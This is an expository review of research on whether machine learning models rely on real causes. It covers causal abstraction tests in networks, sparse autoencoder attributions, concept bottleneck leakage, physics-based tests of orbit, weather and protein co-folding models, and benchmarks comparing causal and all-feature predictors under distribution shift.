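This is unusually direct evidence of causal agreement inside a network, and it accompanies better performance on hard cases. But the two networks compared are very different, so theentire comparison doesn't show that the structure produced the accuracy. The match was also only partial. Because the sample contained only correct answers, the experiment couldn't show whether BERT's errors come from departures from the algorithm. For lung cancer, no one has the algorithm that assigns the labels, so a successful swap would show only what causes the model's diagnosis.

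### Which mappings to allow

So far, the examples have assumed that each variable has its own set of neurons. Networks usually spread a variable over many neurons that also carry other variables. Suppose the adding network has only two neurons in its middle layer:

n₁ = 0.6S + 0.8z

n₂ = 0.8S − 0.6z

and outputs 1.4n₁ + 0.2n₂, which equals S + z. Swapping n₁ between the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (4, 7, 9) gives 19.44, and swapping n₂ gives 6.56. Neither is the predicted 14. But the combination 0.6n₁ + 0.8n₂ equals S exactly, and swapping that combination while leaving 0.8n₁ − 0.6n₂ alone gives 14.

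Distributed alignment search, the method of *Finding Alignments*, finds such combinations through training. It leaves the network unchanged and adjusts a rotation of its activations until swaps in the rotated coordinates match the causal model as often as possible. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) applies the same kind of search to addition in Llama, a family of language models from Meta.

However, the definition of causal abstraction does not limit the mapping to rotations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly weak conditions, if the mapping can be any reversible function, then any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it. The main conditions are that every layer represents different inputs differently, that each possible output can be produced from some state of each layer, and that the network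 is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps.

A flexible enough mapping can identify the network's input from a layer's state, then compute the value of any variable in any algorithm from that input. When a swap creates a new combination of values, the reverse mapping can send it to whichever state produces the output that the algorithm predicts. The network can then pass the test because of computation done by the mapping.

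The experiments support this even when the network can't do the task. In one task, a network must decide whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. With non-linear mappings, a small network with random, untrained weights reached an interchange accuracy of over 80%. With linear mappings, a trained network's interchange accuracy fell in its third layer, which would suggest that the algorithm's variables are easier to find in earlier layers. This difference between layers disappeared with non-linear mappings.

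A second task used the Pythia language models. In a sentence where Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the model must name Juana. Only the two largest of the four models learned to do this, yet non-linear mappings matched the same algorithm almost perfectly to untrained models of every size. For the largest model, the most complex mapping had nearly perfect interchange accuracy throughout training, although the model only started to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. Linear mappings followed the model's performance more closely, but they also sometimes scored higher than the model.

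The theorem guarantees that a mapping exists but not that anyone can find it. Sutter and colleagues also tried an implausible algorithm that only stores the first object, and even their non-linear mappings stayed at about 50%, probably because they were too small. The mapping for the language task worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed when the names had not appeared in training, so an ordinary held-out test would not have exposed the problem.

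### Replies that restrict the mapping

Thomas Icard and co-authors accept the theorem in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025). In their view, even a contrived mapping shows how one could control the network, so the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense. But a good explanation should also predict what the network will do with untried inputs. For example, a child who compares shapes and facial expressions by a general rule should be able to apply it to arrows, and if the child fails, the general rule was the wrong explanation.

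Icard and co-authors restrict mappings by this standard, and regard linearity as a useful rule of thumb. They cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear mappings helped predict a language model's behaviour on variants of a task, such as a price given in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars. This matters for whether internal structure adds anything to test results, because ordinary tests can't cover every variant. But the restriction may exclude real structure. Small recurrent networks can store sequences non-linearly, although Icard and co-authors knew of no large pretrained language model that represents a causal variable this way.

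Linear mappings can mislead too. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine a language model with one direction, a, that makes the next verb plural when it is positive, and another direction, g, that records the gender of the subject but influences nothing. Some numbers show how a swap can connect the two:

| | a (controls the verb) | g (records gender) | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
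| "The man next to the counter" | −0.5 | −1 | is |
| "The woman next to the counter" | −0.5 | 1 | is |
| First sentence, after a swap along the direction halfway between a and g | 0.5 | 0 | are |

The swap copies one number from the second sentence, and that number is higher only because of gender. Writing it back along the halfway direction raises both a and g by 1, so the verb becomes plural. Without the intervention, the model never chooses plural verbs for women, although the experiment appears to show that it does.

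A similar illusion can arise for a hypothesis that researchers find plausible. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. A benchmark for interpretability methods includes the hypothesis that language models do the same. If Llama 3.1 8B stored the carry as a separate variable, then copying its value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations could not produce this effect reliably, but a rotation followed by a more flexible linear map of only two dimensions could.

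But when the experimenters removed those two dimensions, the model's accuracy on additions fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. Language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so the model may still normally use those two dimensions. Sutter and colleagues also found that the direction separating sums with a carry from sums without one was perpendicular to the direction that changed the answer, but in a real case of subject-verb agreement, the corresponding directions could line up.

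An analyst who finds "smoking" in a diagnostic network by such a search therefore needs more evidence than a high interchange accuracy. The same search should fail on an untrained copy of the network, its result should hold for new kinds of patients, and removing the feature should make the diagnoses worse. The last check matters because *Does the Model Use the Feature?* found that features with a strong effect under intervention can contribute little when a model runs normally.

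### Attributions to sparse autoencoder features

An interchange intervention starts from a hypothesis about the network, while a sparse autoencoder produces candidate features without one. The autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers usually name a feature after the texts that activate it most strongly, but those texts show only what the feature correlates with, not what it does.

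In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested whether attribution methods identify the features that affect a model's output. They trained probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, using a dictionary of 32,768 features for one layer of GPT-2 small. Several attribution methods, including SHAP, then scored how much each feature contributed to the probes' outputs. To measure the features' actual effects on GPT-2, they raised one feature at a time and recorded how much the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word changed.

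With a non-linear probe and 116 features, the rankings from three attribution methods correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80. Their correlations with the measured effects were much lower:

| Method | Correlation with the size of the effect | Correlation with its direction |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Gradient × input | 0.20 | −0.03 |

Only the first two correlations with size remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Agreement among the methods was therefore not evidence that they had found the features with the largest effects. The scores were even less informative about direction, which is one of the three tests of causal agreement. Scores for individual sentences correlated more strongly with direction than averages over all sentences did, but still only at about 0.1.

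The methods also performed unevenly when the experimenters edited the text. SHAP identified the changed features with an AUC of 0.79 when they added a clause expressing an opinion to a neutral sentence, but its AUC was 0.52, barely better than chance, when they deleted the one word that carried the sentiment.

The attribution methods may still have computed the right scores, because the scores explained the probes, while the interventions measured GPT-2. A probe may rely on a feature that doesn't affect GPT-2's next-word predictions, so some of the mismatch probably arises because the network contains information it doesn't use. Several methods applied to the same probe can therefore produce identical scores that misdescribe the network. The study also covers only one small model, one layer and one task. Even a feature with a large measured effect is a cause of GPT-2's output, not of a reviewer's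 opinion of a film.

### Leakage in concept bottleneck models

Concept bottleneck models have named features built into the network, so researchers don't have to search for them. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes these models as having two stages. The first turns the input into values for concepts that people understand, and the second predicts the target from those values alone. Both stages are trained to predict the target, and the first is also trained to match human labels for the concepts.

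If the concepts are the known causes of the target, such a model may seem to have causal agreement by design. But a concept's value can carry information that its name doesn't mention, which researchers call leakage. Suppose the lung cancer network has a concept called "smoking", and the first stage learns these values:

| | Make A scanner | Make B scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Smoker | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Non-smoker | 0.1 | 0.0 |

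The concept is correct for every patient when rounded to the nearest whole number, and its average squared error is 0.005 if the four groups are equally large. But the second stage can use it to tell the makes apart, because 1.0 and 0.1 occur only with make A. This lets the model diagnose every patient correctly in the hospital group's data, where all cancer cases come from make A scanners. Training therefore favours the leak, because it barely reduces the concept's accuracy and greatly improves the prediction of the target.

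Intervening on the "smoking" concept can make the model look sound. Changing its value from 1.0 to 0.0 changes the diagnosis from cancer to no cancer, as it should if smoking matters. However, changing it from 1.0 to 0.9 also changes the diagnosis to no cancer, although both values mean "smoker", and changing it from 1.0 to 0.1 leaves the diagnosis as cancer, although 0.1 means "non-smoker". Although smoking causes cancer and the number called "smoking" causes the diagnosis, the part of the number that determines the diagnosis represents the scanner.

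In the original design, the second stage is only a weighted sum, which can't separate the makes using this one value but can with two. Suppose a concept for tar deposits has the value 0.9 for all smokers and 0.0 for all non-smokers. Then "smoking" minus "tar" is 0.1 for make A and 0 for make B, so a weight of 50 on the difference adds 5 points to the score of everyone scanned on make A. In this case, the large negative weight on "tar" is a warning sign.

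Rounding each concept to 0 or 1 before the second stage would remove this leak, but it would also remove any legitimate uncertainty in the values. Rounding would not help if the first stage's mistakes depended on the scanner, for example if it classified doubtful cases as smokers only when the scans came from make A.

Some designs add a separate channel for information that the named concepts don't cover, so that storing it in the concepts does less to improve the model's predictions. Madsen and colleagues built a language model, Steerling-8B, that combines such a channel with over 33,000 named concepts. They report that as they trained models with more computing power, a larger share of the prediction passed through the concepts. This share is relevant to the test of exclusive reliance, but it counts any information that has leaked into a concept as if it belonged there.

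## Tests on physical systems whose laws are known

A network's feature named "smoking" can contain information about the scanner, so feature names don't establish what the network relies on. When the laws of a physical system are known, an experimenter can check this more directly by changing the input, calculating how the output should change, and seeing whether the model's output changes in the same way.

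Suppose a model predicts how long a ball takes to fall in a vacuum, and in its training data the heavier balls always fell from greater heights. The law is t = √(2h/g), where h is the height and g the acceleration due to gravity. Quadrupling the height alone should double the time, and changing the mass alone should not affect it. A model that relies partly on mass can predict accurately on test data where heavier balls also fall from greater heights, but fail when height and mass are varied separately.

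These checks cover all three tests of causal agreement and need neither attribution scores nor access to activations. The law also holds for combinations that never occurred in the data, such as a heavy ball dropped from a low height, so a wrong prediction there is a real error. By contrast, a medical model's prediction for a patient who could not exist is hard to interpret. However, the checks only cover the changes that someone tries.

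### Planetary orbits and Newton's law

Kepler predicted the positions of planets by treating their orbits as ellipses. Newton later explained the ellipses by a force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two bodies' masses and r is the distance between them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that learns to predict positions also learns the force. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict where each planet would be next. On new solar systems, its R² was above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was roughly a thousandth of that from assuming the planets stay still.

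In Newtonian mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities make up the state of the system, and the state determines everything that follows. The researchers used an "inductive bias probe" to test whether the transformer generalises from this state:

1. Invent a quantity that depends only on the state.
2. Retrain the transformer on 100 examples of that quantity.
3. Record its predictions for other orbits.
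4. Repeat with 100 such quantities, and compare the results with those of an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state.

If the transformer generalises from the state, it should make similar predictions for orbits with similar states and different predictions for orbits with different states. It did poorly on both counts.

The probe is easier to follow in the board game Othello, where different orders of moves can lead to the same board. Here the experimenters gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, retrained a network on some of the labels, and calculated two scores over many repetitions:

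respecting state: how often two move orders that lead to the same board get the same prediction

distinguishing state: how often two different boards get different predictions

A transformer's top predicted move was legal 99.9% of the time, but its two scores were only 0.70 and 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. It was worst at telling apart boards that allow the same next moves, where its second score fell to 0.46. It had apparently learned few distinctions beyond those its training task required. The same may be true of the orbit model, since a network can predict positions from ellipses without computing a force.

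Vafa and colleagues also retrained the orbit model to predict the force itself. For our own solar system they supplied 1% of the true forces, and the predictions for the rest were poor. They then retrained it on forces from thousands of simulated systems and applied symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to five samples of its predictions:

| Source | Formula for the force, up to a constant |
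|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂/r² |
| Sample 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| Sample 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| Sample 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Sample 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Sample 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance at all. The oracle's predictions yielded Newton's law in all five samples.

This comparison is a little unfair to the transformer. The oracle received each planet's mass, but the transformer couldn't work it out from the orbit, because a planet's own mass hardly affects its path in these simulations. The missing masses can't explain the failure in our own solar system, though, because the experimenters had rescaled the forces there so that only direction and relative size mattered. A variant with two bodies of similar mass also produced a wrong formula, m₁/e^r.

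So a network can predict almost perfectly without responding lawfully. It is less clear whether more lawful networks do better on new tasks. The paper reports correlations of 0.46 to 0.97, without their signs, between a combination of the two Othello scores and performance on tasks such as judging which colour has more pieces on the board. Recalculating them from the published accuracies gives almost the same sizes but negative signs, so networks with better scores tended to do worse on the new tasks. An untrained network with an extreme score accounts for much of this, but the correlations are also negative among the five trained networks alone.

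The researchers also gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) an orbit of 450 points with 10 force values, without telling them that the values were forces. Most of the models' force predictions for the other points were poor, though later models may do better. Building some physics into a model can help. Lemos and colleagues, whom the paper cites, built Newton's laws of motion into a network's design and recovered the law of gravity from orbital data.

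### How weather models respond to disturbances

AI weather models learn to predict the next state of the atmosphere from the current one. Most train on about 40 years of reanalysis, a record of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model, and many have no physical equations built in. *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model* (Hakim and Masanam, 2023) tests one of them, Pangu-Weather, with four experiments whose outcomes meteorologists know from theory and observation.

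Each experiment started from an average atmosphere, smoother than any real day in the training data. If x̄ is this average state and N(x) is the model's prediction one step after state x, the experimenters calculated

next state = N(x) − [N(x̄) − x̄] + f

The bracketed term is the model's own drift from the average, so subtracting it keeps the undisturbed atmosphere unchanged. The researchers then changed the atmosphere in one region, either at the start or through a constant push f. They expected an immediate global response, because nothing in the training prevented one.

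Instead, the disturbances spread outwards as they do in the real atmosphere. In one experiment, the researchers created an area of low pressure with no wind. After an hour, air was moving towards it at about 5 metres per second, and within six hours the wind had turned to blow almost parallel to the lines of equal pressure, as the Earth's rotation requires. In another, weak low-pressure systems over the subtropical Atlantic grew into hurricanes only if they were at least about 5 hPa (a unit of air pressure) deep. Removing all water vapour made a strong one decay, as expected, since moisture is a known cause of hurricanes.

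Hakim and Masanam describe the agreement as qualitative. They chose the experiments subjectively and didn't run the same ones on a physics-based model. Still, in this case an accurate model's responses to conditions unlike its training data were consistent with known physics.

However, Pangu-Weather responds incorrectly to very small disturbances. In the real atmosphere, tiny errors grow fastest at the smallest scales and then spread to larger ones, which is called the butterfly effect. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of Pangu-Weather with different time steps. The 24-hour version lacked the butterfly effect, and its forecasts were skilful for 9.3 days. The 1-hour version came much closer to the physics, but its forecasts were skilful for only 2.0 days. Accumulated error may explain some of the loss, because the 1-hour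 version has to take 24 times as many steps.

A simplified system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones showed the same pattern. Networks trained only on the slow variables, at long time steps, forecast them well without reproducing the butterfly effect. Networks of the same design trained on all the variables, at short time steps, reproduced the growth of small errors roughly correctly, but their forecasts were about seven times worse. Hassanzadeh and colleagues suggest that coarse data let a network learn how small scales usually affect large ones without also learning the rapid error growth of the small scales. If so, a model that departs from a known law can forecast large-scale weather more accurately, and full agreement is not necessary for reliability.

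Other uses depend directly on how a model responds to changed inputs. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) searched for small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona (2022) that would make a weather model turn it into an extreme storm. The resulting storm followed a path like that of Hurricane Sandy (2012), but its central pressure was more than 20 hPa lower. Emergency planners can learn from this storm only if the real atmosphere would respond to those changes as the model did.

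### Cyclones stronger than any in the training data

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can learn about the strongest storms from weaker ones. They trained 25 versions of the weather model FourCastNet, five on each of five data sets. One data set was complete, and another left out every sample in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hPa, which removed roughly all Category 3 to 5 cyclones and a quarter of the data. A control set was equally small but kept all of these storms.

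They then tested the models on 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 with pressures below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5. The models trained on strong storms forecast them fairly well, though they tended to underestimate their strength. In forecasts from the models trained without strong storms, pressures barely fell below 980 hPa. When a forecast started from a storm already stronger than any in their training data, these models predicted that the storm would weaken. For Hurricane Lee (2023), all of their forecasts stayed above 980 hPa, and nothing in them indicated that they were unreliable.

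Ordinary tests would not have revealed this, because all the versions were about equally accurate on global weather and on weaker cyclones. The models trained without strong storms also predicted the paths of the Category 5 cyclones about as well as the others.

The remaining two data sets left out strong cyclones from only one ocean region, either the Western Pacific or the North Atlantic. Models trained on these data sets did much better on the missing region's storms, and often predicted pressures well below 970 hPa. What they had learned about strong cyclones in one ocean partly carried over to another. But deep low-pressure systems outside the tropics, which remained in all the data sets, did not help with tropical cyclones, probably because different processes drive the two kinds of storm.

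Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts obeyed a known physical law. Above the lowest layer of air, the wind around a cyclone approximately satisfies

g × (slope of the pressure surface) = V²/r + fV

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, V the wind speed, r the distance from the centre, and f here a number that depends on latitude and the Earth's rotation. The pressure surface is the height at which the air has a given pressure. For example, at 20° latitude, a wind of 50 metres per second 50 km from the centre requires this surface to rise by about 5 metres per kilometre.

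The storms in the training data obeyed this balance. Within about 200 km of the centre, forecasts broke it to a similar degree whether the models had complete training data or none of the strong storms. Success on the strongest cyclones therefore depended on having similar storms in the training data, not on obeying the balance. Since neither group of models obeyed it, the experiment can't show whether a model that did would extrapolate better. The researchers doubt that enforcing the balance would be enough.

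Pangu-Weather, the model that Hakim and Masanam tested, has a weakness similar to FourCastNet's. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone paths better than physics-based models overall, but did worse on rare storms that turn suddenly. Its responses followed physical laws in a few classical experiments, but that did not guarantee good forecasts of unusual events.

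Newer models are better at forecasting cyclones. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, compared several with the physics-based forecasts of the European weather centre ECMWF. One of them, FGN, forecast position better for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could score. FGN and GenCast, another recent model, still made peak winds too weak, but after correction for such biases, both reproduced the relationship between strong winds and low pressure. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* reports that a model trained further on a dedicated cyclone database predicts intensity better than a specialised regional model. Neither study removed strong storms from the training data, so their results don't show whether these models would pass the test that FourCastNet failed.

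### Drug molecules and altered binding sites

Co-folding models predict the three-dimensional structure of a protein bound to a small molecule, such as a drug. AlphaFold3, the best-known of these models, placed the molecule within 2 ångströms of its true position in about 81% of cases in one benchmark, compared with 38% for the best earlier method. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) tested whether such models respond to the forces that hold the molecule in place.

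They started with a protein called CDK2, which binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. They changed the 11 building blocks of the protein that touch ATP, either replacing them with the smallest one, which removes nearly all of the attraction, or with bulky ones that fill the pocket, or with ones of opposite character. In separate tests they changed the molecule instead, for example by attaching up to five methyl groups to glucose, which weakens its bonds with another protein. They also ran physics-based simulations to estimate how likely each molecule was to stay bound:

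| Change | Simulated chance of staying bound | Predictions of the four co-folding models |
|---|---|---|
| None (ATP) | 61% | all place ATP in the pocket |
| Attraction removed | 42% | all keep ATP in the pocket |
| Pocket filled | 0% | two keep ATP fully inside, two move it partly |
| Character reversed | 0% | ATP stays in or near the pocket |
| None (glucose) | 91% | all place glucose in the pocket |
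| One methyl group | 81% | three barely move glucose, one expels it |
| Five methyl groups | 0% | three move it out to varying degrees but keep it nearby, one expels it |

The clearest failures were in the filled and reversed pockets, where some predictions had overlapping atoms. The simulations show that the right response isn't always obvious even when the laws are known. Masters and colleagues expected the first change to displace ATP, but ATP often stayed in place in the simulation. They also credit the model Chai-1 with correctly expelling glucose after one methyl group was added, although the simulation agrees better with the three models that barely moved it.

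The problem extends beyond CDK2. The researchers applied the three pocket changes to 285 protein complexes and ran AlphaFold3 on each. Among predictions with a confidence score above 80, 78% were correct for the original protein. After the changes, 42% to 52% still put the molecule in the same place. A high confidence score therefore did not show that the model had responded to the change.

One likely cause is that the models search databases for related proteins and use them as inputs. Changing a few building blocks barely alters which relatives the search finds, so the models receive almost the same information. The protein's family is a proxy for the shape and chemistry of its pocket. This proxy predicts well because related proteins in nature usually bind similar molecules in similar places, and it fails when someone changes the pocket without changing the family.

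*Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* found that the accuracy of co-folding models depends strongly on how similar a case is to the training data. This is consistent with reliance on familiar patterns, but it doesn't show that a model that followed physical laws more closely would do better on unfamiliar proteins. A researcher studying a well-known family of proteins may still get accurate structures from a co-folding model. But these models often mispredict how mutations affect binding, which matters if the researcher wants to know whether a mutation will stop a drug from binding.

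## Comparisons on real data from different populations

Researchers can't calculate how a model of diabetes or job loss should respond to a changed input, because no law of nature determines who will develop diabetes or lose a job. They can instead train models in one population, test them in another, and vary which features the models receive. When Nastl and Hardt did this on 16 tasks, models restricted to known causes never predicted better in the new population than models that used every available feature. In later papers, researchers mostly accept this result but disagree about why it occurs.

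### The sixteen tasks

The tasks are yes-or-no predictions about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Fourteen come from *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023), which pairs each training population with a different test population. In one task, models that predict income are tested on people in New England after being trained on people from the rest of the United States. In another, models that predict deaths in hospital are tested on patients with Medicare, the public insurance for older people, after being trained on patients with other kinds of insurance.

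Nastl and Hardt consulted published research, government sources and a medical practitioner to sort the features. They call a feature causal if it almost certainly affects the target and it is hard to argue that the target affects it. Their wider "arguably causal" set adds features that may both affect the target and respond to it, and features whose effect is plausible but uncertain. Effect features are those that the target almost certainly affects, with no good case for the reverse. The diabetes task shows how this works:

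| Group | Features |
|---|---|
| Causal (4) | education, having smoked at least 100 cigarettes, sex, marital status |
| Added in the arguably causal set (13) | body mass index, income, current smoking, diet, alcohol, exercise, mental health and others |
| Effect features (6) | high blood pressure, high cholesterol, a recent cholesterol check, stroke, heart disease, health insurance |
| Other (2) | state, year of the survey |

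Body mass index is not in the strict causal set because diabetes can also change a person's weight, for example through insulin treatment. The models were trained on white respondents and then made predictions for respondents of other races.

For every task, Nastl and Hardt trained models on all features, on the arguably causal set and on the causal set. They used 12 learning methods on eight of the tasks and 23 on the other eight, which had several training environments, and tried 50 settings of each method. This gives 42,000 models for the main results. They chose the settings using data from the training population only, and then compared three quantities:

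in-domain accuracy = share of correct predictions for new cases from the training population

out-of-domain accuracy = share of correct predictions in the test population

shift gap = out-of-domain accuracy − in-domain accuracy

A shift gap of −0.05 means that the model lost five percentage points when it moved.

### What happened in the new populations

The main results, allowing for ties within the error bars, were:

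| Finding | Tasks |
|---|---|
| All features were at least as accurate as causal features in both populations | 16 of 16 |
| Arguably causal features were at least as accurate as causal features in both populations | 16 of 16 |
| Causal features did little better than always giving the most common answer | 7 of 16 |
| All features lost significantly less accuracy than causal features | 7 of 16 |
| All features and arguably causal features lost about the same amount | 15 of 16 |
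| Adding effect features to the causes improved out-of-domain accuracy | 5 of 5 |

The size of the advantage varied a lot between tasks. In the diabetes task, answering "no" for everyone is about 87% accurate in the training population, and the models Nastl and Hardt plotted differ by only about one percentage point. In the income task, out-of-domain accuracy ranges from roughly 60% to 80% depending on the features. The conclusions also held for balanced accuracy, which gives both answers equal weight however rare one of them is.

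A model can have a good shift gap even if it has learned almost nothing. If it always gives the most common answer, its gap depends only on how common that answer is in each population. The model using causal features had a better shift gap than the model using all features on only one task, hospital mortality, and it did so by predicting that every patient would survive.

On all five tasks that had effect features, models using only those features did no better than always guessing the most common answer in the training population. On two of the tasks, they did extremely badly in the new population. But effect features improved predictions when models could combine them with causes. The earlier example of smoking and coughing has the same pattern.

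### Checks on the sorting

Some of these judgements about causes are probably wrong, as Nastl and Hardt acknowledge, so they trained another 468,000 models, mostly to test whether mistakes would matter. On all but one task, removing any single feature from the causal set never produced a model that beat the full set. Adding any single feature to the arguably causal set left out-of-domain accuracy similar or improved it. They also drew 500 random subsets of features for each of 14 tasks, and none significantly outperformed the full set except on that same task.

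The exception was ASSISTments, an online learning tool, where the task is to predict whether a student solves a problem at the first attempt. The training data came from around 700 schools and the test data from ten others. Models predicted better at the new schools without the feature that records which skill a problem tests, such as rounding. All the feature subsets that beat the full set left it out. Nastl and Hardt don't explain this result. The mix of skills differed greatly between the training and test schools, so the models may have had too few examples of some skills to learn how difficult they were. The result doesn't support relying on causal features, because the feature that made predictions worse is one of the clearest causes in the study.

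Automatic methods didn't find better causes than the arguably causal set. On the eight tasks with enough training environments, invariant risk minimization and similar methods never improved on standard models trained on that set. Invariant causal prediction could run on six tasks and returned features for only one, unemployment. It chose the person's relationship to the head of the household and whether the person had worked in the past week, which is a consequence of being unemployed.

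On four of the six tasks, invariant causal prediction rejected every subset of features, meaning it found no set of available features whose relation to the target stayed the same even across the training environments. With samples this large, the test can also reject a set because of small errors in the fitted model. But the minimax theorem assumes that an invariant set exists, and the test found no evidence of one on these four tasks.

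### The choice of causes

The theorem also requires the complete set of direct causes, and the strict causal sets were far from complete. For hospital mortality, the strict set contained 5 of 7,491 features: age, sex, ethnicity, height and weight. A doctor would need more than these to estimate a patient's chance of surviving intensive care. Age is a major risk factor for diabetes but isn't among that task's 25 features. The hypertension task trains on people of normal or low weight and tests on people who are overweight or obese, but weight isn't a feature. It is an unmeasured cause, like the dietary cause in the earlier example.

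The sorting rule makes this problem worse. It admits a feature to the strict causal set only if the target could hardly affect it, which favours fixed attributes such as sex, race and birthplace. These mostly act through long chains of other causes, and each link can differ between populations. Birthplace, for example, may affect income through schooling, language and the local labour market. More direct causes, such as a person's occupation, often respond to the target, so the rule moves them to the wider, arguably causal set. That set is therefore the fairer test of the theory, and it performed much better than the strict one but still didn't beat using all features.

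Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, argue that the features chosen as causes weren't stable. They used plots that Nastl and Hardt had made after their experiments, showing how much each feature's relation to the target changed between populations. They looked at income, public health insurance and voting, the tasks where models using all features had the largest advantage. Many of the features whose relation to the target changed most were in the causal or arguably causal sets, including birthplace and race for income, and age and difficulty seeing for public insurance. For many features outside both sets, the relation hardly changed.

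Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the causal labels were wrong or there were unmeasured confounders. A third explanation is possible, because the plots score each feature separately, and the relation between one cause and the target can change even if the target's own mechanism does not, as in the earlier example of filtered cigarettes.

Their criticism that Nastl and Hardt didn't check stability before choosing features is a less convincing objection to the comparison. Checking which features are stable between two populations requires labelled data from both, and anyone with such data could select stable features directly, whether or not they are causes. The comparison tested whether causal knowledge helps when those data are missing, which is when people most need it.

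Machlanski and colleagues also simulated a case where causes do win. The target is

y = ax + s(b · r) + noise

where x is the causal feature, r stands for the other features, and s is 1 in training. They compared a linear regression on x with one on x and r, first in a test population where s is still 1, and then in one where s is −1. The regression on all features did better in the first population and worse in the second.

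A simple version shows where the ranking changes. Let there be a single extra feature r, let a = b = 1, and let x, r and the noise be independent with variance 1. The mean squared errors are then:

x only: 1 + s²

x and r: 1 + (1 − s)²

At s = 1, the error is 2 without the extra feature and 1 with it. At s = −1, it is 2 without the feature and 5 with it. The two errors are equal at s = ½, so using the feature increases the error only when the feature has lost more than half its influence.

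This simulation shows that dropping a feature helps when its relation to the target reverses, but it doesn't show that such features tend not to be causes. If the equation describes how y arises, intervening on r changes y, so r is a cause whose effect differs between populations.

### Hidden confounders and their proxies

Nastl and Hardt removed the features outside the causal sets one at a time and found that removing some of them reduced accuracy in the new population. For income, these included marital status, insurance through an employer and the year of the survey. For voting, they included opinions on topics such as abortion and gun control, and for sepsis, the hospital dataset a patient came from. Nastl and Hardt suggest that many of these features carry information about people's social and economic circumstances, or the groups they belong to, that no column in the table measures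 directly.

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) build a general explanation on this idea in *When Shift Happens*. In their account, environments differ because the distribution of a hidden confounder differs. A feature that varies with the confounder can then help a model adjust, even if the feature has no effect on the target.

Suppose that poverty, W, raises both people's exposure to a toxin, X, and the severity of a disease, Y. Nobody has measured poverty, but the hospital happens to know the age of each patient's phone, Q:

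X = W + noise

Y = X + W + noise

Q = W + noise

All variables have mean 0 in training. The variance of W and of the first two noise terms is 1, and the noise in Q has variance 0.25. In a new region, the average of W is 3 units higher. The best linear predictors from the training data have these errors:

| Features | Error in the training population | Error in the poorer region |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure only | 1.50 | 3.75 |
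| Exposure and phone age | 1.17 | 1.42 |
| Exposure and poverty itself | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Phone age has no effect on the disease, but including it in the model prevents most of the loss in performance caused by the shift. If auditors rejected the model for using phone age, the hospital would end up with a worse model.

The benefit depends on phone age continuing to follow poverty. If a promotion changes the average phone age by 3 while poverty stays the same, the error of the model with phone age rises to 5.17, and the error of the model with exposure alone stays at 1.50. A change of about 0.87 makes the two models equally accurate. Reddy and colleagues avoid this problem in their theory by assuming that the environment acts only through the confounder. Someone who wants to use a proxy has to judge whether the hidden cause or the proxy's connection to it is more likely to change.

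### The decomposition of predictive information

Reddy and colleagues support their explanation with an equation. Mutual information, I(A; B), measures in bits how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let F be the features a model computes, Ŷ its prediction and E the environment. Rearranged slightly, the equation is

I(Y; Ŷ) = I(F; Y | E) − I(F; Y | Ŷ) + ½[I(Y; E) − I(Y; E | F)] + ½[I(F; E) − I(F; E | Y)]

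The term I(F; Y | E) is the information the features contain about the target within an environment. The term I(F; Y | Ŷ) is the information about the target that the features contain but the prediction does not use. The square brackets contain the shifts between environments in the target, the target given the features, the features, and the features given the target.

They then argue that the two brackets vanish if a hidden confounder influences both the features and the target, provided that either all the features cause the target or the target causes all the features. If so, a model should learn as much as possible about the relations specific to each environment, not only those that hold in all of them.

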